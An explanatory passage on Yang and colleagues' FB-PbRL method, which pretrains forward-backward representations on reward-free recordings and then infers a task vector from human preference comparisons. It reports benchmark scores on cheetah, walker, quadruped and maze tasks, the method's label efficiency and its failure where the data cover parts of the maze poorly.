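Yang and colleagues have another way to reduce how much must be learned from preference labels. Their method, FB-PbRL, first uses recordings without rewards or preferences to learn where different behaviours lead. It then uses the labels only to learn which of those outcomes people want.

The pretraining estimates how often the agent will visit each later state and action after starting from a given one, with distant visits discounted. Storing this for every pair of states would be impossible, so the method approximates it as a product of two learned lists of numbers:

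$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a;\,s',a')\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s',a').$$

B describes the place reached, F describes where the policy is heading, and z is a list of a few hundred numbers that specifies a task. For any z, the policy takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. Someone who knew the true reward could calculate z by averaging B(s, a) r(s, a) over the recordings and would have a policy without further training.

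With comparisons instead of rewards, the method looks for the z that best explains them. It averages B over each segment and minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\big(z^{\top}\bar B(\text{preferred})-z^{\top}\bar B(\text{rejected})\big).$$

Suppose B had just two numbers, one for how far the drawer is open and one for how close the gripper is to the handle. (The real numbers have no such simple meaning.) If the preferred segment averages 0.8 and 0.5 and the rejected one 0.1 and 0.9, the label shifts z towards the difference, (0.7, −0.4), which favours an open drawer over a nearby gripper. While B stays fixed, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward that is linear in B. The method has no separate reward network, but z still defines a reward, which is simple enough to learn from a small number of labels.

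In the next step, the method fine-tunes F, B, the policy and z together, so that B becomes better at distinguishing what people care about. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that kept the pretraining but used a separate reward model to guide the fine-tuning. The average scores with 2,000 scripted labels, out of a possible 1,000, were:

| Tasks (four in each group) | Best two-stage method without this pretraining | Pretraining, search for z only | Pretraining with a separate reward model | Full method |
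|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 537 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 601 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 714 | 847 |
| Point in a maze | 338 | 69 | not tested | 571 |

(The paper gives 345 as the search-only cheetah average, which doesn't match its four task scores.) Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the separate reward model better than the other studies do. Removing the reward model added 85 to 162 points. Pretraining with a reward model gained more than that over the best two-stage method on the cheetah and walker, and less on the quadruped. However, those methods also differ in their policy algorithms.

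Pretraining used 5 million recorded steps for each robot and took about 20 hours, but one pretrained model was used for all four tasks. On a walker task, fine-tuning surpassed the strongest earlier method in about an hour.

Yang and colleagues tested the method with fewer labels, building all the comparisons from 400 segments of 25 steps each. The quadruped did almost as well with 200 pairs as with 2,000. On the walker, with fewer than 500 pairs, the method fell behind a rival by at most 10%. That rival had pretrained similarly and then received 10,000 steps labelled with the true reward. The tests on human labels used 200 pairs for pressing a button and 100 for turning a pen, but the pen labels were unreliable, which makes those results hard to interpret.

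Like linear reward models, the method also needs compared segments that differ enough along every direction of B. Yang and colleagues' error bound grows when the segments hardly differ along some direction, and it includes a separate term for errors in the pretraining. In the maze, the exploratory recordings were concentrated in the top-left room, where every episode began, and rarely reached the bottom-right one. With 2,000 comparisons, the full method scored 927 on reaching the top-left goal and 6 on reaching the bottom-right goal.
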